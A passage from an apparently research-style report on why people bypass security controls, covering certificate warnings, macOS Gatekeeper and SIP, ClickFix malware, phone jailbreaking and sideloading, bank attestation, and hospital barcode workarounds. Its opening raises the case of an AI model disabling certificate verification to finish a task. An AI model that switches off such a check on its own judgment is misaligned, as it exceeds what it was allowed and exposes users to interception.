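Copilot ran on GPT-4o in Mousavi's study, and stronger models than either GPT-4o or GPT-5.5 are now available. More importantly, none of these experiments tested an assistant in the situation of the developer with the test server, where a certificate error blocks the task and turning off the check would let the assistant finish. An assistant that can run its own code may face that choice often.

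### Browser warnings

A browser user who meets a certificate error can usually continue to the site, but doing so exposes only that user. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used anonymous data from Chrome and Firefox and found that users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 33.0% of Firefox's.

Part of the gap came from the browsers' designs. Chrome let users continue with one click, while Firefox required several steps. Firefox also remembered the decision by default, so a regular visitor to a badly configured site might see the warning only once. Chrome showed the warning repeatedly, and its rate rose each time the user continued.

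Chrome's designers then tested alternatives. Felt and colleagues (2014) showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning, and the click-through rate fell from about 68% to 56%. A later redesign added a bright button for returning to safety and hid the option to continue behind a link. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt and colleagues, 2015) reported that nearly 30% more users then stayed away from the site. Most still did not understand the warning, and the increase came from the visual cues and the extra effort needed to continue.

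The people who clicked through certificate warnings may not have been careless. Herley argued in 2009 that virtually all the certificate warnings users saw were false alarms. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer et al., 2017) examined more than 300 million certificate errors in Chrome and traced more than half to causes such as a wrong clock on the user's computer or a Wi-Fi login page. A user who has seen ten warnings and no attack can correctly conclude that most warnings are false alarms, even though the eleventh could be an attack.

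HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a 2012 standard, lets a website stop users from bypassing certificate errors. On a secure visit, the site sends the browser an instruction to use only encrypted connections for a set period, such as a year. If a certificate error occurs during that time, the browser shows an error page with no option to continue. The first visit is unprotected because the browser has not yet received the instruction, so browsers also come with a list of sites whose operators have requested this protection.

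HSTS also shifts the burden of a false denial toward the site owner, who can fix the problem. If an owner forgets to renew a certificate, visitors to a site without HSTS can click through a warning, but visitors to a site with HSTS cannot get in, and the owner loses business until the certificate is valid again. Chrome's developers still kept a bypass for software development, a phrase that a user can type on the error page. They changed the phrase after it spread through blogs and social media.

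### Free certificates and shorter lifetimes

One developer Fahl interviewed used a self-signed certificate because those from an authority "cost a lot". Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that opened to the public in 2015, removed that reason by issuing certificates for free. Software on the server proves control of the domain, then obtains the certificate and renews it automatically. Test servers remain a problem because public authorities will not certify private names such as "localhost".

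Certificates now have to be renewed more often. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime in three steps. Suppose a company has 200 certificates and an employee spends 30 minutes renewing each one by hand:

| Maximum lifetime | In force from | Renewals a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | September 2020 | 183 | 92 |
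| 200 days | March 2026 | 365 | 183 |
| 100 days | March 2027 | 730 | 365 |
| 47 days | March 2029 | 1,553 | 777 |

If automating each certificate takes three hours, the company has to spend 600 hours once. Recovering that time would have taken six and a half years under the old limit, so renewing by hand was reasonable, but it takes about nine months under the 47-day limit. Shorter lifetimes therefore add so much work to manual renewal that most organisations will probably automate, and they should then spend less time on renewals than they did before.

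Some equipment, such as old printers and network devices, cannot renew its own certificates. The new limits apply only to publicly trusted authorities, so an administrator can give such a device a long-lived certificate from a private authority. This is safe if every program that connects to the device is set up to trust that authority. A program that isn't will get a certificate error, which its developer can still suppress with `verify=False`.

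## macOS Gatekeeper and System Integrity Protection

macOS has two default-deny controls. Gatekeeper blocks downloaded programs that Apple has not checked. System Integrity Protection (SIP) stops programs from changing the operating system's own files, even with full administrator rights. Mac owners can override either control, and they often have good reasons to. But malware authors now give owners instructions for overriding Gatekeeper, so Apple has made this harder.

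### What Gatekeeper checks

When a browser downloads a program, it attaches a quarantine mark to the file. According to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, when the owner first opens the program, Gatekeeper checks that a developer registered with Apple signed it, that nobody has altered it since, and that Apple has "notarized" it, meaning that Apple has scanned it and found no known malware. The owner also has to confirm that they meant to open a program, in case they mistook the file for a document.

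Harmless programs can fail these checks. Registration costs about $100 a year, which the developer of a free tool may not want to pay. Syracuse University's *Open a Mac app from an unidentified developer* notes that some programs are older than the registration scheme, and explains how to override Gatekeeper for software the university knows to be good. Gatekeeper can also block programs that Apple has approved. *Sequoia Removes Gatekeeper Contextual Menu Override* (Tsai, 2024) reports that many of Tsai's customers hit a bug in which macOS described notarized programs as "damaged" and refused to open them.

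For years, an owner could override Gatekeeper in a few seconds by holding down the Control key, clicking the program, choosing "Open" and confirming. Apple removed this shortcut in macOS Sequoia in 2024. The owner now has to try to open the program, go to the security settings, click a button that stays there for about an hour, and enter a password. This is needed only once for each program, because the exception is permanent. An employer that manages its staff's Macs can block the override.

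### What System Integrity Protection adds

Before System Integrity Protection (SIP) arrived in 2015, an installer could rewrite any file on the Mac once the owner typed an administrator's password. According to Apple's *About System Integrity Protection on your Mac*, SIP allows only software that Apple has signed and specially authorised to change the protected folders, which hold most of the operating system. Other programs can still write to the folders meant for them.

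Apple's *System Integrity Protection* describes SIP as a form of mandatory access control, with rules that "can't be overridden". Programs can't override them, but owners can turn SIP off by restarting the Mac in recovery mode and typing a command. Requiring the restart helps protect the Mac because malware can't complete this process without the owner's help.

Turning SIP off removes its protection against every program on the machine, whereas overriding Gatekeeper lets only one program run. An owner can control parts of SIP separately, but The Eclectic Light Company's *Controlling System Integrity Protection using csrutil* (2024) advises keeping it fully on unless there is a very good reason not to.

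Most people who turn off SIP do so because a program or device needs deeper system access than Apple allows. SIP stops some window managers, which rearrange the windows on a screen, from loading code into Apple's desktop software. Programmers may need to turn SIP off to test drivers, the software that operates hardware. Vendors sometimes help customers disable it. Dell published instructions for doing so for its own security products, but noted that customers who approved its drivers by hand did not need to. The need has shrunk over time. According to *How to turn off System Integrity Protection on your Mac*, many developers disabled SIP in its early days, before most programs worked with it.

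### The Google updater that stopped Macs from starting

On 23 September 2019, film and television editors in Los Angeles found that their Macs would not restart. Many used Avid's editing program, Media Composer, and early reports blamed either Avid or a virus. TheWrap reported a warning to Avid users not to restart their machines in case they lost their work.

Mac administrators compared cases in an online chat and traced the fault to Keystone, the program that updates Google's Chrome browser. A new version of Keystone tried to delete `/var`, a link to a folder that macOS needs in order to start. SIP normally protects the link, so the deletion failed on most Macs, but Macs with SIP off lost the link and could no longer start (Rich Trouton, quoted in Tsai, 2019).

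Google confirmed the bug and paused the update. In *Chrome Update Impacts Some macOS Systems* (2019), Google said the bug could not affect Macs running OS X 10.11 or later with SIP enabled. Macs running older versions, which never had SIP, were also vulnerable. Google first published commands to repair the damage, then recommended reinstalling macOS, which did not require erasing the disk.

The 2019 Chrome update that stopped some Macs from rebooting hit video editors hard because many had disabled SIP to use their equipment. Production Expert's *Avid CEO Responds to Rumours About Apple Mac Pro Reboot Issues* (2019) quotes a report that video professionals had to disable SIP to use third-party graphics cards. Y.M.Cinema Magazine's *Chrome update crashed Mac Pro when editing on Avid* (2019) adds that many did so for external audio and video devices. Avid's Media Composer did not itself require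 SIP to be disabled. Engadget's *Chrome update prevents some Macs from rebooting properly (updated)* (2019) first reported that it did, then added Avid's denial.

So an editor who turned SIP off for a graphics card lost protection against a bug in Google's web browser updater. Someone deciding whether to disable SIP would probably have thought about malware, and a careful editor might have judged that risk small, but few would have considered a bug in ordinary software. Red Hat's Insights failure, by contrast, spared the customers who had disabled SELinux.

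### How malware coaches its victims

An attacker can try to get past Gatekeeper by looking for a flaw in it or, often more easily, by asking the owner to override it. Tsai quotes a 2024 article by Arin Waichulis about criminals who copied popular programs such as Slack and added malware. They designed an installation window with instructions to right-click the program and choose "Open", a shortcut that a university help desk might also have recommended.

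Another program, Cthulhu Stealer, posed as a popular Mac cleaning tool or a video game. Gatekeeper warned that it was unsigned. If the victim continued anyway, the malware showed a fake Apple window prompting for the Mac's password.

Gatekeeper worked correctly in these cases, and the victims overrode it because they believed they were installing something they wanted. A criminal who can persuade the owner can exploit any override the owner can use. Apple's *Open an app by overriding security settings* calls such overrides "the most common way that a Mac gets infected with malware", though it gives no figures.

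### Whether a harder override helps

Apple announced the end of the Control-click shortcut in August 2024. An early test version of Sequoia had let owners use it again after one visit to the settings, but a later version removed it completely. The writer John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, asked where the shortcut's victims were. He suggested that either Apple's staff were protecting themselves from blame or Apple was hiding a serious problem. The fake installation windows show that criminals did exploit the shortcut, but not how often they succeeded.

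It is harder to answer Tsai's own objection that someone fooled by a fake program wants to open it and may follow six instructions as willingly as two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people each try to open a program that Apple has not notarized. The program is harmless for 9,900 of them and malware for the other 100. In both groups, 90% open the program when the old shortcut is available, but only 50% do when they have to take the longer route.

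- The number of infections falls from 90 to 50, a reduction of 40.
- The number of people who open a harmless program falls from 8,910 to 4,950, a reduction of 3,960.

In this example, Apple has stopped 99 people from using a harmless program for each infection it has prevented. That may still be worthwhile, since an infection can empty a bank account and a missing tool is usually a nuisance. But malware comes with instructions for getting past the block, and a hobbyist's tool may not. If those instructions get 80% of the malware's victims past it, the longer route prevents only 10 infections, and for each one it stops 396 people from using a harmless program.

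Apple has also limited owners' ability to turn Gatekeeper off. Before Sequoia, an owner could effectively do so with one typed command. The Eclectic Light Company's *Can you disable Gatekeeper and XProtect?* (2026) reports a test on macOS 26.6 in which the same command only let the owner choose to allow programs that are signed but not notarized, while Gatekeeper and its malware scanner kept running. Apple's security guide still states that users can disable Gatekeeper completely.

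### From Gatekeeper to Terminal

Criminals avoid Gatekeeper's warning with "ClickFix" attacks, in which a web page shows a fake error or CAPTCHA and tells the visitor to resolve it by pasting a command into Terminal. The command can download malware without the quarantine attribute, so Gatekeeper may never check it.

Security companies report that ClickFix attacks are common, though they sell protection against them. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* cites ESET's estimate that ClickFix activity rose more than 500% in the first half of 2025, but the estimate does not appear to cover only Macs. Moonlock (2026), a Mac security company, calls ClickFix the main way attackers first get in, although advertising software still accounts for most of what Mac scanners detect. Individual campaigns can be fairly small. SC Media's *New macOS stealer uses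 social engineering and coercion* (2026) reports the security company Group-IB's finding that one program had at least 100 victims in 33 countries in about two months. If a victim refused to give a password, the program kept closing essential programs for up to 83 hours.

Apple responded in March 2026 by adding a warning to Terminal in macOS 26.4. According to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, the warning appears when someone pastes text into Terminal from a browser, a messaging program or a similar source. The user can still paste the text. The warning appears only if the user has not opened Terminal for more than 30 days and the Mac has no common programming tools, and it does not appear in the first 24 hours after the Mac is set up.

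These conditions are a sensible answer to false denials. A programmer who pastes commands all day never sees the warning, so has no reason to look for a way to turn it off. Somebody who has never used Terminal sees it when a criminal is most likely to be giving the instructions. Apple treats known malware more strictly. If macOS recognises a pasted command as malicious, it blocks the command, and according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) it offers no option to continue.

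According to 9to5Mac, the warning held attackers off for about two weeks. Researchers at Jamf, which sells Mac management software, then found a version of the attack that opened Script Editor, another program built into macOS, with the malicious script already loaded. The victim never used Terminal, so no paste warning appeared. The protections still stop some attacks. Chris (2026) reports in *ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit* that in September 2026 a fake HBO Max advertisement on Reddit led Mac users to a malicious command, which macOS blocked.

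Apple tightened quarantine again that month. The part of macOS that starts background programs no longer accepts configuration files that carry the quarantine mark. *macOS 27 Golden Gate* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the security researcher Patrick Wardle on the change.

### Homebrew and the small developers

Many programmers install Mac software with Homebrew, a free command-line tool. Homebrew used to offer an option to leave off the quarantine mark, which let users skip Gatekeeper's checks. In late 2025 its maintainers began to withdraw the option, partly because Apple was making Gatekeeper harder to override. Workbrew, which sells a version of Homebrew for businesses, reports that Homebrew also set a September 2026 deadline for removing desktop programs that lack a signature or notarization.

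Users can still remove the mark by hand, but they must do so for each program and may have to repeat it after updates. At least one user replied that the only practical choice left was to loosen Gatekeeper for the whole machine. If users do this, withdrawing the narrow exception will have led them to weaken Gatekeeper more broadly.

The restrictions also harm small developers. The developer Sarah Reichelt, whom Tsai quotes, concluded that releasing a Mac program without a paid Apple account had become "virtually impossible". The reviewer Jason Snell accepted that unsigned programs can carry malware and that Apple meant well, but he thought the new route went much too far and seemed designed to drive people away from any program that Apple had not notarized. Kyle Howells, another critic, argued that frequent requests for permission and passwords teach people to stop reading them. That would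 help malware such as Cthulhu Stealer, which depends on a victim typing a password into a convincing window.

Apple responds that developers should have their programs notarized. iClarified's *Apple Will Make It Harder to Run Unnotarized Apps in macOS Sequoia* (2024) quotes an Apple announcement that describes the notarization scan as automatic, so notarization is much lighter than App Store review. According to WWDC Notes, Apple also told developers in 2019 that Mac owners would always be able to run any program they chose. Apple gives Mac owners far more freedom than iPhone owners.

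Apple has kept that promise in the literal sense. For a company that sells software, the fee is trivial and notarization is a reasonable requirement. The objection is much stronger for developers who give their programs away, because they have to pay Apple every year or accept that many potential users will give up at the warning.

### How many Macs run without them

There is very little evidence on how many owners have turned off either control. Mr. Macintosh (2019), a blog for Mac administrators, estimated that the Google updater had affected thousands of users, a small share of all Mac owners. That figure includes Macs too old to have SIP and leaves out Macs with SIP off that never received the faulty update, so it gives only a rough idea of how many people had disabled SIP in 2019 and doesn't cover later years.

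Gatekeeper overrides would be even harder to count. A survey of settings would miss owners who had approved individual programs, which is the kind of override that malware usually prompts users to make. It could also count protected Macs as unprotected, because in the Eclectic Light Company's test, one of Apple's status commands reported that Gatekeeper's checks were disabled on a Mac that was still carrying them out.

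## Jailbreaking, rooting and sideloading phones

In most countries, iPhones lack the Mac setting that lets owners open a program Apple has not checked. Since 2007 some owners have "jailbroken" their iPhones, using a flaw in the software to remove Apple's restrictions. Android owners can "root" a phone to gain full control of its operating system, or "sideload" an app by installing it from outside the official store. These people own their phones, and the company that set the policy earns money from what they install on them.

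### What each act removes

A phone protects its owner in several ways. The official store reviews apps before offering them. The operating system runs each app in a "sandbox" that keeps the app away from other apps' data. The bootloader, the program that starts the phone, checks that nobody has altered the operating system.

| Act | What the owner gains | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sideloading | Apps from outside the official store | The store's review |
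| Rooting or jailbreaking | Control over the system and other apps | The sandbox, for any app that gets full access |
| Unlocking the bootloader | A different operating system | Usually the check at start-up |

Sideloading removes less protection than jailbreaking or rooting. Android still runs a sideloaded app in a sandbox, asks the owner before giving it access to the camera or contacts, and scans it for known malware. Sideloading also gives the app no deeper access to the operating system. *Sovereign Smartphone* (2021) uses contact-tracing apps as an example, since sideloading could not have given them functions that the operating system lacked.

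Rooting removes much more of a phone's protection. Malware on an ordinary phone has to exploit a flaw in the system to take full control, which is hard. LERSSE's *Android Rooting*, from a security laboratory at the University of British Columbia, warns that taking full control becomes easy on a rooted phone. Rooting tools usually ask the owner to approve each app that wants full access, so the phone's safety depends largely on which apps the owner approves.

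### Whose policy it is

Unlike an employee who breaks a security rule, a phone owner bears most of the harm if a jailbreak goes wrong, which is a good reason to let the owner decide. But some of the harm falls on others, because a bank may have to refund stolen money and criminals can use an infected phone to attack other people.

Vendors have mixed motives for these restrictions. Apple and Google have usually taken between 15% and 30% of app sales in their stores, which fits Schneier's view that such restrictions protect a market. *To Root or Not to Root?* (Chao, Ho et al., 2013) compares the restriction to a car maker's rule that customers buy tyres only from designated shops. Its economic model, based on a survey of students in Hong Kong and Shanghai, predicted that a strict ban on jailbreaking would shift sales from Android phones to iPhones. A vendor's profit from a restriction does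 not show that its security reason for the restriction is false.

### Why owners did it

The first iPhone had no app store and lacked features that cheaper phones had. Jay Freeman, who created Cydia, the main store for jailbreak software, complained that the phone did not even have Snake or Hangman, according to iPhone in Canada's *The History of iPhone Jailbreaking*. Website owner Austin Evans told Infosecurity Magazine for *Jailbroken devices* that later jailbreakers were either people, typically young, who wanted pirated apps or "power users" who wanted to do more with the phone.

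Chao and colleagues concluded that people jailbroke phones mainly to get paid apps for free. In their model, making all apps free cut the predicted share of jailbroken smartphones in Hong Kong from 65.4% to 18.7%. This is weak evidence about motives because the questionnaire defined jailbreaking as a way to download paid apps for free. The model also seems to overestimate how common jailbreaking was, since only 13% of the students in Hong Kong and 29% of those in Shanghai said they had done it.

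Other surveys of Android owners found different reasons. China Internet Watch reports that 80% of respondents to a 2014 survey by the Chinese internet company Tencent had rooted their phones, mainly to install a newer version of the system or try another one. Softpedia's *More and more mobile users want to root their handsets* also gives useless pre-installed apps and poor battery life as reasons. In a 2022 reader poll by Android Authority, a news site for enthusiasts, 19.7% of respondents had rooted phones, and their comments mentioned blocking advertisements, recording calls and making better backups.

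Neither of those figures is a reliable estimate of the share of all owners who root their phones, since people who do are more likely to answer a survey about it. Gadget Hacks' *All the Reasons You Should Root Your Phone* quotes a much lower estimate of 7.6% from Kaspersky, which sells security software. According to LERSSE, Google's scanner detected rooting apps on about 2.5 million devices, well under 1% of the Android phones then in use. That count would have missed phones whose owners had turned off the scanner or removed the rooting app after using it.

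### Why iPhone jailbreaking declined

Millions of people once used jailbreaks, and for a time an owner could jailbreak an iPhone by visiting a website. By 2017 the practice had largely collapsed. In *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*, Franceschi-Bicchierai and Merchant (2017) attribute the collapse to changes in supply and demand.

The supply of jailbreaks shrank because Apple improved the iPhone's security. Cult of Mac explains that a complete jailbreak came to need several valuable exploits (working methods of using a flaw). Many of the people who could find them had joined Apple or private security firms, and the rest could sell their discoveries for large sums. In 2015 the exploit broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a jailbreak that worked remotely. Anyone who released a jailbreak for free gave up the chance of such a payment, and Apple would fix the flaw soon after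 publication.

Demand for jailbreaking fell because Apple added the features people had jailbroken their phones to get, starting with the App Store in 2008 and copy and paste in 2009. Freeman told Franceschi-Bicchierai and Merchant that jailbreaking had once offered "killer features" and now offered only small modifications. He described a "death spiral" in which the loss of users attracted fewer developers, which left people with less reason to jailbreak.

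The iPhone's history alone cannot show which cause mattered more, but Android offers a partial comparison. Some Android makers let owners unlock the bootloader, so rooting those phones doesn't require a rare exploit. Interest in rooting seems to have fallen on Android too. Android Authority observed that phone makers had built in many features that used to require rooting, which suggests that a vendor can reduce circumvention a good deal by supplying what people want. The site also mentioned a deterrent, that rooted phones have trouble with payment and banking apps.

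### What the harms amount to

In November 2009 a worm called Ikee spread among jailbroken iPhones whose owners had installed a remote login program without changing the phone's factory password, "alpine". Ikee only replaced the wallpaper with a picture of the singer Rick Astley, but a second worm got in the same way and targeted customers of the Dutch bank ING. Changing the password protected a jailbroken phone from both worms.

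The KeyRaider malware was more serious. In 2015 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that it had stolen more than 225,000 Apple accounts from owners of jailbroken iPhones, who had picked it up from add-ons on a Chinese jailbreaking site. Other add-ons, downloaded about 20,000 times, let other jailbreakers get paid apps for free by charging the purchases to the stolen accounts without the owners' knowledge.

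Rooting tools can also help attackers directly. Zhang, She and Qian's *Android Root and its Providers* studies companies whose software roots a phone with one click, often by exploiting a flaw in Android. Malware authors can reuse these exploits on the phones of people who never chose to root them.

The main figures on sideloading come from Google. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, reported that Google had found over 50 times more malware from internet-sideloaded sources than on Google Play. By March 2026 the figure was over 90 times, according to Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*. Neither announcement explains how Google counted the malware, and Google has an interest in the result because it runs Google Play.

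If the 90 is a rate per installation, both sides of the argument could be right. In a country where 1% of installations are sideloaded, sideloading would account for about 48% of the malware installed, and the official store for the other 52%. Android Authority's *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* (2026) objects that millions of people have encountered malware in Google Play, which can be true even if sideloading is far riskier per app. The average also covers both fake banking apps and everything from F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue that builds its free apps from published source code.

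### How banks check a phone

A bank cannot stop customers from rooting their phones, but its app can refuse to run on them. It does this through attestation, in which a phone supplies signed evidence about its own state. *Vronicle* (2021) describes how SafetyNet, an earlier Google system, worked:

1. The app gives Google's software on the phone a number for use only once, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
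2. That software collects information about the phone and sends it to Google.
3. Google returns a signed report on whether the owner has rooted the phone, unlocked its bootloader or installed another operating system.
4. The bank checks the signature and decides whether to serve the customer.

Owners could cheat at step 2 because the checks ran inside the operating system, which the owner of a rooted phone controls. A tool called Magisk could hide the evidence of rooting. Google responded with checks that rely on a protected part of the phone's processor, and Magisk alone could not defeat them. Cyber Security News reports that developers of rooting and jailbreaking tools keep updating them to evade detection.

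Banks have a fair case, since malware with full control of a phone could read passwords or alter a payment. But attestation tests whether a phone is in an approved state, not whether it is secure. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) points out that the current Apple and Google systems measure an app when it loads but not while it runs. A phone that no longer receives security updates can also pass Google's ordinary test.

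A phone running GrapheneOS, a version of Android with extra protection against attacks, generally fails that test because Google has not certified the system. It can fail even if the user has not rooted it and has locked the bootloader again after installation so that the start-up check still works. The customer cannot correct this false denial. The bank could, by using another form of Android attestation that lets an app accept GrapheneOS specifically, but it would have to do that work for a small number of customers. Until it does, a GrapheneOS user has to change banks, use a website or carry a second phone.

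### What the law allows

US copyright law prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including a phone's operating system. The Library of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, and in 2010 it granted one for jailbreaking phones. Apple had objected that jailbreaking would damage the iPhone's "ecosystem". Apple did not object when the exemption came up for renewal in 2012, but trade groups for publishers, film studios and software companies argued that jailbreaking encouraged piracy. Chao and colleagues report the Copyright Office's finding that these groups had not shown any significant relationship between the two. The exemption has covered tablets since 2015, and the latest renewal, from October 2024, lasts until October 2027.

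The exemption protects an owner from a copyright claim. It does not require Apple to make jailbreaking possible, and a bank may still block the phone.

Competition laws go further and place duties on the vendor. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Apple has had to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024, and it later let some developers offer apps from their own websites. Japan's smartphone act, in full force since 18 December 2025, also requires Apple and Google to allow rival stores, but not downloads straight from websites. Both laws permit security measures, and Apple still checks every app that iPhone owners install by these routes. Neither law gives owners a right to root access.

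Google lost a US antitrust case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. *Challengers Approach* (Liu and Gedlu, 2026) reports that rival stores have begun to appear inside Google Play. Slashdot's *Google Begins Certifying Registered App Stores For Android* (2026) explains that this results from a court order for US users, and that stores elsewhere can join a voluntary registration programme that opened on 1 December 2026.

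### Android developer verification

In August 2025 Google announced that every app on a certified Android phone would have to come from a developer who had registered and proved their identity. Certified phones are those Google has approved to carry its own apps, and they include most Android phones outside China. Frey compared the rule to an airport identity check, which confirms who a traveller is without searching their bags. Under the rule, a criminal whose app Google had removed could not return the next day under a new name. The rule was to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and spread to other countries from 2027.

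F-Droid replied in September 2025 that the plan would end the project. It said it could not force thousands of volunteer developers to register, and that registering their apps itself would mean seizing the exclusive right to distribute them. F-Droid also argued that Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, already disables harmful apps wherever they come from. An open letter in February 2026, which Nextcloud (2026) reproduces, said that registration would also shut out activists, people in countries under sanctions and developers with good reason to stay anonymous. Forty-one organisations signed it within two days.

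By then, Google had already made a concession by promising a route for experienced users in *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2025). Forsythe also described the attack that worried Google most. A scammer phones a victim, says their bank account is in danger, and talks them through installing a "verification app", which is malware that reads the security codes the bank sends. Warnings are little use because the scammer stays on the line and tells the victim to ignore them.

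The resulting "advanced flow" came out in August 2026. Simons (2026) lists the steps in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. The owner opens the developer settings, chooses to allow apps from unverified developers, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone, waits 24 hours, and then returns to allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. Google's *Android developer verification* explains that the restart cuts off a scammer's call or remote access and the wait gives the victim time to think. Owners can avoid the wait by installing apps from a computer over a cable.

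The rules took effect on 30 September in the first four countries for apps from participating stores. On 19 November Google announced that the worldwide rollout would begin in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's store, and extend to all app sources over several months. As of December 2026, most Android owners have not yet encountered the new check.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports Google's figure that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations. This is weak evidence about small developers, because one very popular app can have more installations than thousands of obscure ones. Students and hobbyists can now share an app with up to 50 devices without paying or showing government identification, but that limit is far too low for an app in a public catalogue.

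### Owners' rights and platform security

The campaign Keep Android Open argues that Google is changing the terms on phones people have already bought, in many cases because Android was open. The EFF, a US digital-rights group, objects more broadly that a company that can block any app will face government demands to use that power, and that a register of developers will attract demands for their names. The EFF cites ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, which Apple removed at least partly in response to government threats. Google soon did the same. If registration had been the only way to reach users, the developers of such an app would have had to give Google their identities first.

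The best reply in Google's defense is that a frightened person following a caller's instructions is not really exercising an owner's freedom. Few owners would object to a phone that made it harder for a stranger to talk them into emptying their bank accounts.

That reply supports the 24-hour wait much better than it supports registration. The wait could interrupt the scam call even if Google kept no register. It also has an advantage over Apple's longer route past Gatekeeper, which a caller could talk someone through in a few minutes. Registration does spare most sideloaders the wait, which applies only to unregistered apps, and may slow down repeat offenders. Google says identity checks have already helped on Google Play, but gives no figure in its announcements. A criminal may also be able to register with someone else's papers.

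HotHardware's *It Begins* judged in September that developers' worst fears would not come true, because users can still install apps from unverified developers. Sideloading will be about as easy as before for an owner who completes the advanced flow once and chooses "indefinitely", but that owner will also have no waiting period when a scammer calls. Keep Android Open still worries that Google could lengthen the wait or remove the option later, because the flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without the owner's consent.

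## Hospitals: barcode medication checks and computer logins

When a nurse bypasses a safety check, the patient bears the risk, whereas phone owners who remove a restriction mostly risk their own money and data. Many hospitals require nurses to scan barcodes before giving a drug, but nurses often skip the scan or scan a copy of the barcode, usually because the proper scan is slow or impossible. Doctors and nurses also share passwords and keep computers logged in to get to patients' records quickly.

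### How the barcode check works

A barcode check helps a nurse confirm five things: the right patient, drug, dose, route (such as by mouth or by injection) and time. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe the usual steps:

1. The nurse scans a staff badge to open the system.
2. The nurse collects the drug and compares its label with the patient's electronic medication record.
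3. The nurse scans the barcode on the drug.
4. The nurse scans the barcode on the patient's wristband.
5. If everything matches the prescription, the nurse gives the drug and records it. If something doesn't match, the system shows or sounds an alert.

After an alert, the nurse can fetch the correct drug, find the correct patient, or override the alert and enter a reason. A nurse can also override the check when a barcode will not scan. The check is a default-deny control because it approves only what it can match, but it is less strict than SELinux because the nurse can override it. The system logs the nurse's decision. Hospitals need the override because a patient may urgently need a drug when the scanner is broken.

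Lichtner and Dowding explain in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that a barcode check can prevent an error only if the nurse finishes it before giving the drug and deals with one patient at a time. A nurse who scans three patients' drugs in the corridor and then carries them all into a room can still mix them up, even if every scan was correct.

### Copied wristbands and repeated scans

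Koppel and colleagues studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and read the systems' logs. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes, and judged that none of the workarounds was malicious.

In one workaround, nurses made extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and scanned those instead of the wristbands. They stuck the copies on computer carts, doorjambs, supply cupboards and the scanner itself, or wore them on belt rings and sleeves. They did this when patients had chewed, soaked or removed their wristbands, or when a cart was too big for the patient's room or had to stay in the corridor, plugged in. A nurse might also do it to avoid waking a sleeping patient.

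Suppose a cart carries copies of the barcodes for the patients in beds 4 and 5. A nurse scans a drug for bed 4 and the copied barcode for bed 4, and gets a match. The nurse then walks to bed 5 by mistake and gives the drug to the wrong patient. The system cannot detect the mistake because it compared only two labels on the cart, and its log shows what appears to be a correct check.

Another workaround involves doses made up of several packets. If a patient needs 200 mg and the pharmacy has supplied four 50 mg tablets, the nurse is supposed to scan all four packets. Some nurses scanned one packet four times, assuming the others were the same. If one of the unscanned packets holds a similar-looking tablet of another drug, the system never checks it. Part of the cause is what the hospital buys and stocks. Some nurses thought the pharmacy should supply the exact dose so that one scan would be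 enough.

Many of the 31 causes fit the explanations in the usable-security research. A bulky cart uses up part of a nurse's compliance budget, while a drug without a barcode makes the rule impossible to follow. Some drugs had a barcode that staff could not scan because it was covered by a label reminding them to scan it.

### What the override logs record

Koppel and colleagues also examined December 2005 override logs from four of the five hospitals. Nurses overrode the drug check for 31,772 of 307,698 doses (10.3%) and the patient check on 6,035 of 142,203 occasions (4.2%). The 4.2% figure is a share of the occasions on which a patient received medicine, so the same patient can appear many times, although the abstract describes it as a share of patients.

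Most of these overrides look like responses to false denials. In more than 90% of the drug overrides, the nurse reported that the barcode would not scan or that the drug had no readable barcode. Missing or unreadable wristbands accounted for 60% of the patient overrides, and equipment problems such as dead batteries for another 22%. These are the nurses' own explanations, and a nurse in a hurry could report a scanning failure after one careless attempt.

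The check also caught mistakes. In the year from June 2006, the same four hospitals recorded 23,828 alerts that apparently led a nurse to change the drug or the patient, or about 2,000 a month. They had recorded about 38,000 overrides in December 2005. The periods differ, so the ratio is only roughly one useful alert for every 19 overrides.

A small British study, *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020), found a similar ratio. Of the 14 warnings observed on one ward, one was for a real error, in which a nurse had picked up antibiotic tablets when the prescription was for an injection. Most of the others appeared because the system could not identify a barcode or needed the nurse to type in the dose.

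One in 14 warnings was useful, compared with one in 1,826 denials in the office example at the start of this report, so nurses have much more reason than most administrators to believe that the control works. But nurses must scan every dose, and only 6% of the scans on the British ward produced a warning. Much of the burden therefore comes from routine scans that find nothing wrong, and fewer false alarms would not reduce that part of it.

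The logs also don't show some of the most dangerous workarounds. An override is recorded along with the nurse's reason, but scanning a copied wristband looks the same in the log as following the procedure. A hospital that punished overrides might therefore get fewer of them and more copied wristbands.

### Workarounds and medication errors in four Dutch hospitals

Researchers can count workarounds more reliably by watching nurses than by reading logs. For *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), trained students accompanied nurses on their rounds in four Dutch hospitals and observed 5,793 drug administrations to 1,230 patients. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the students were recording.

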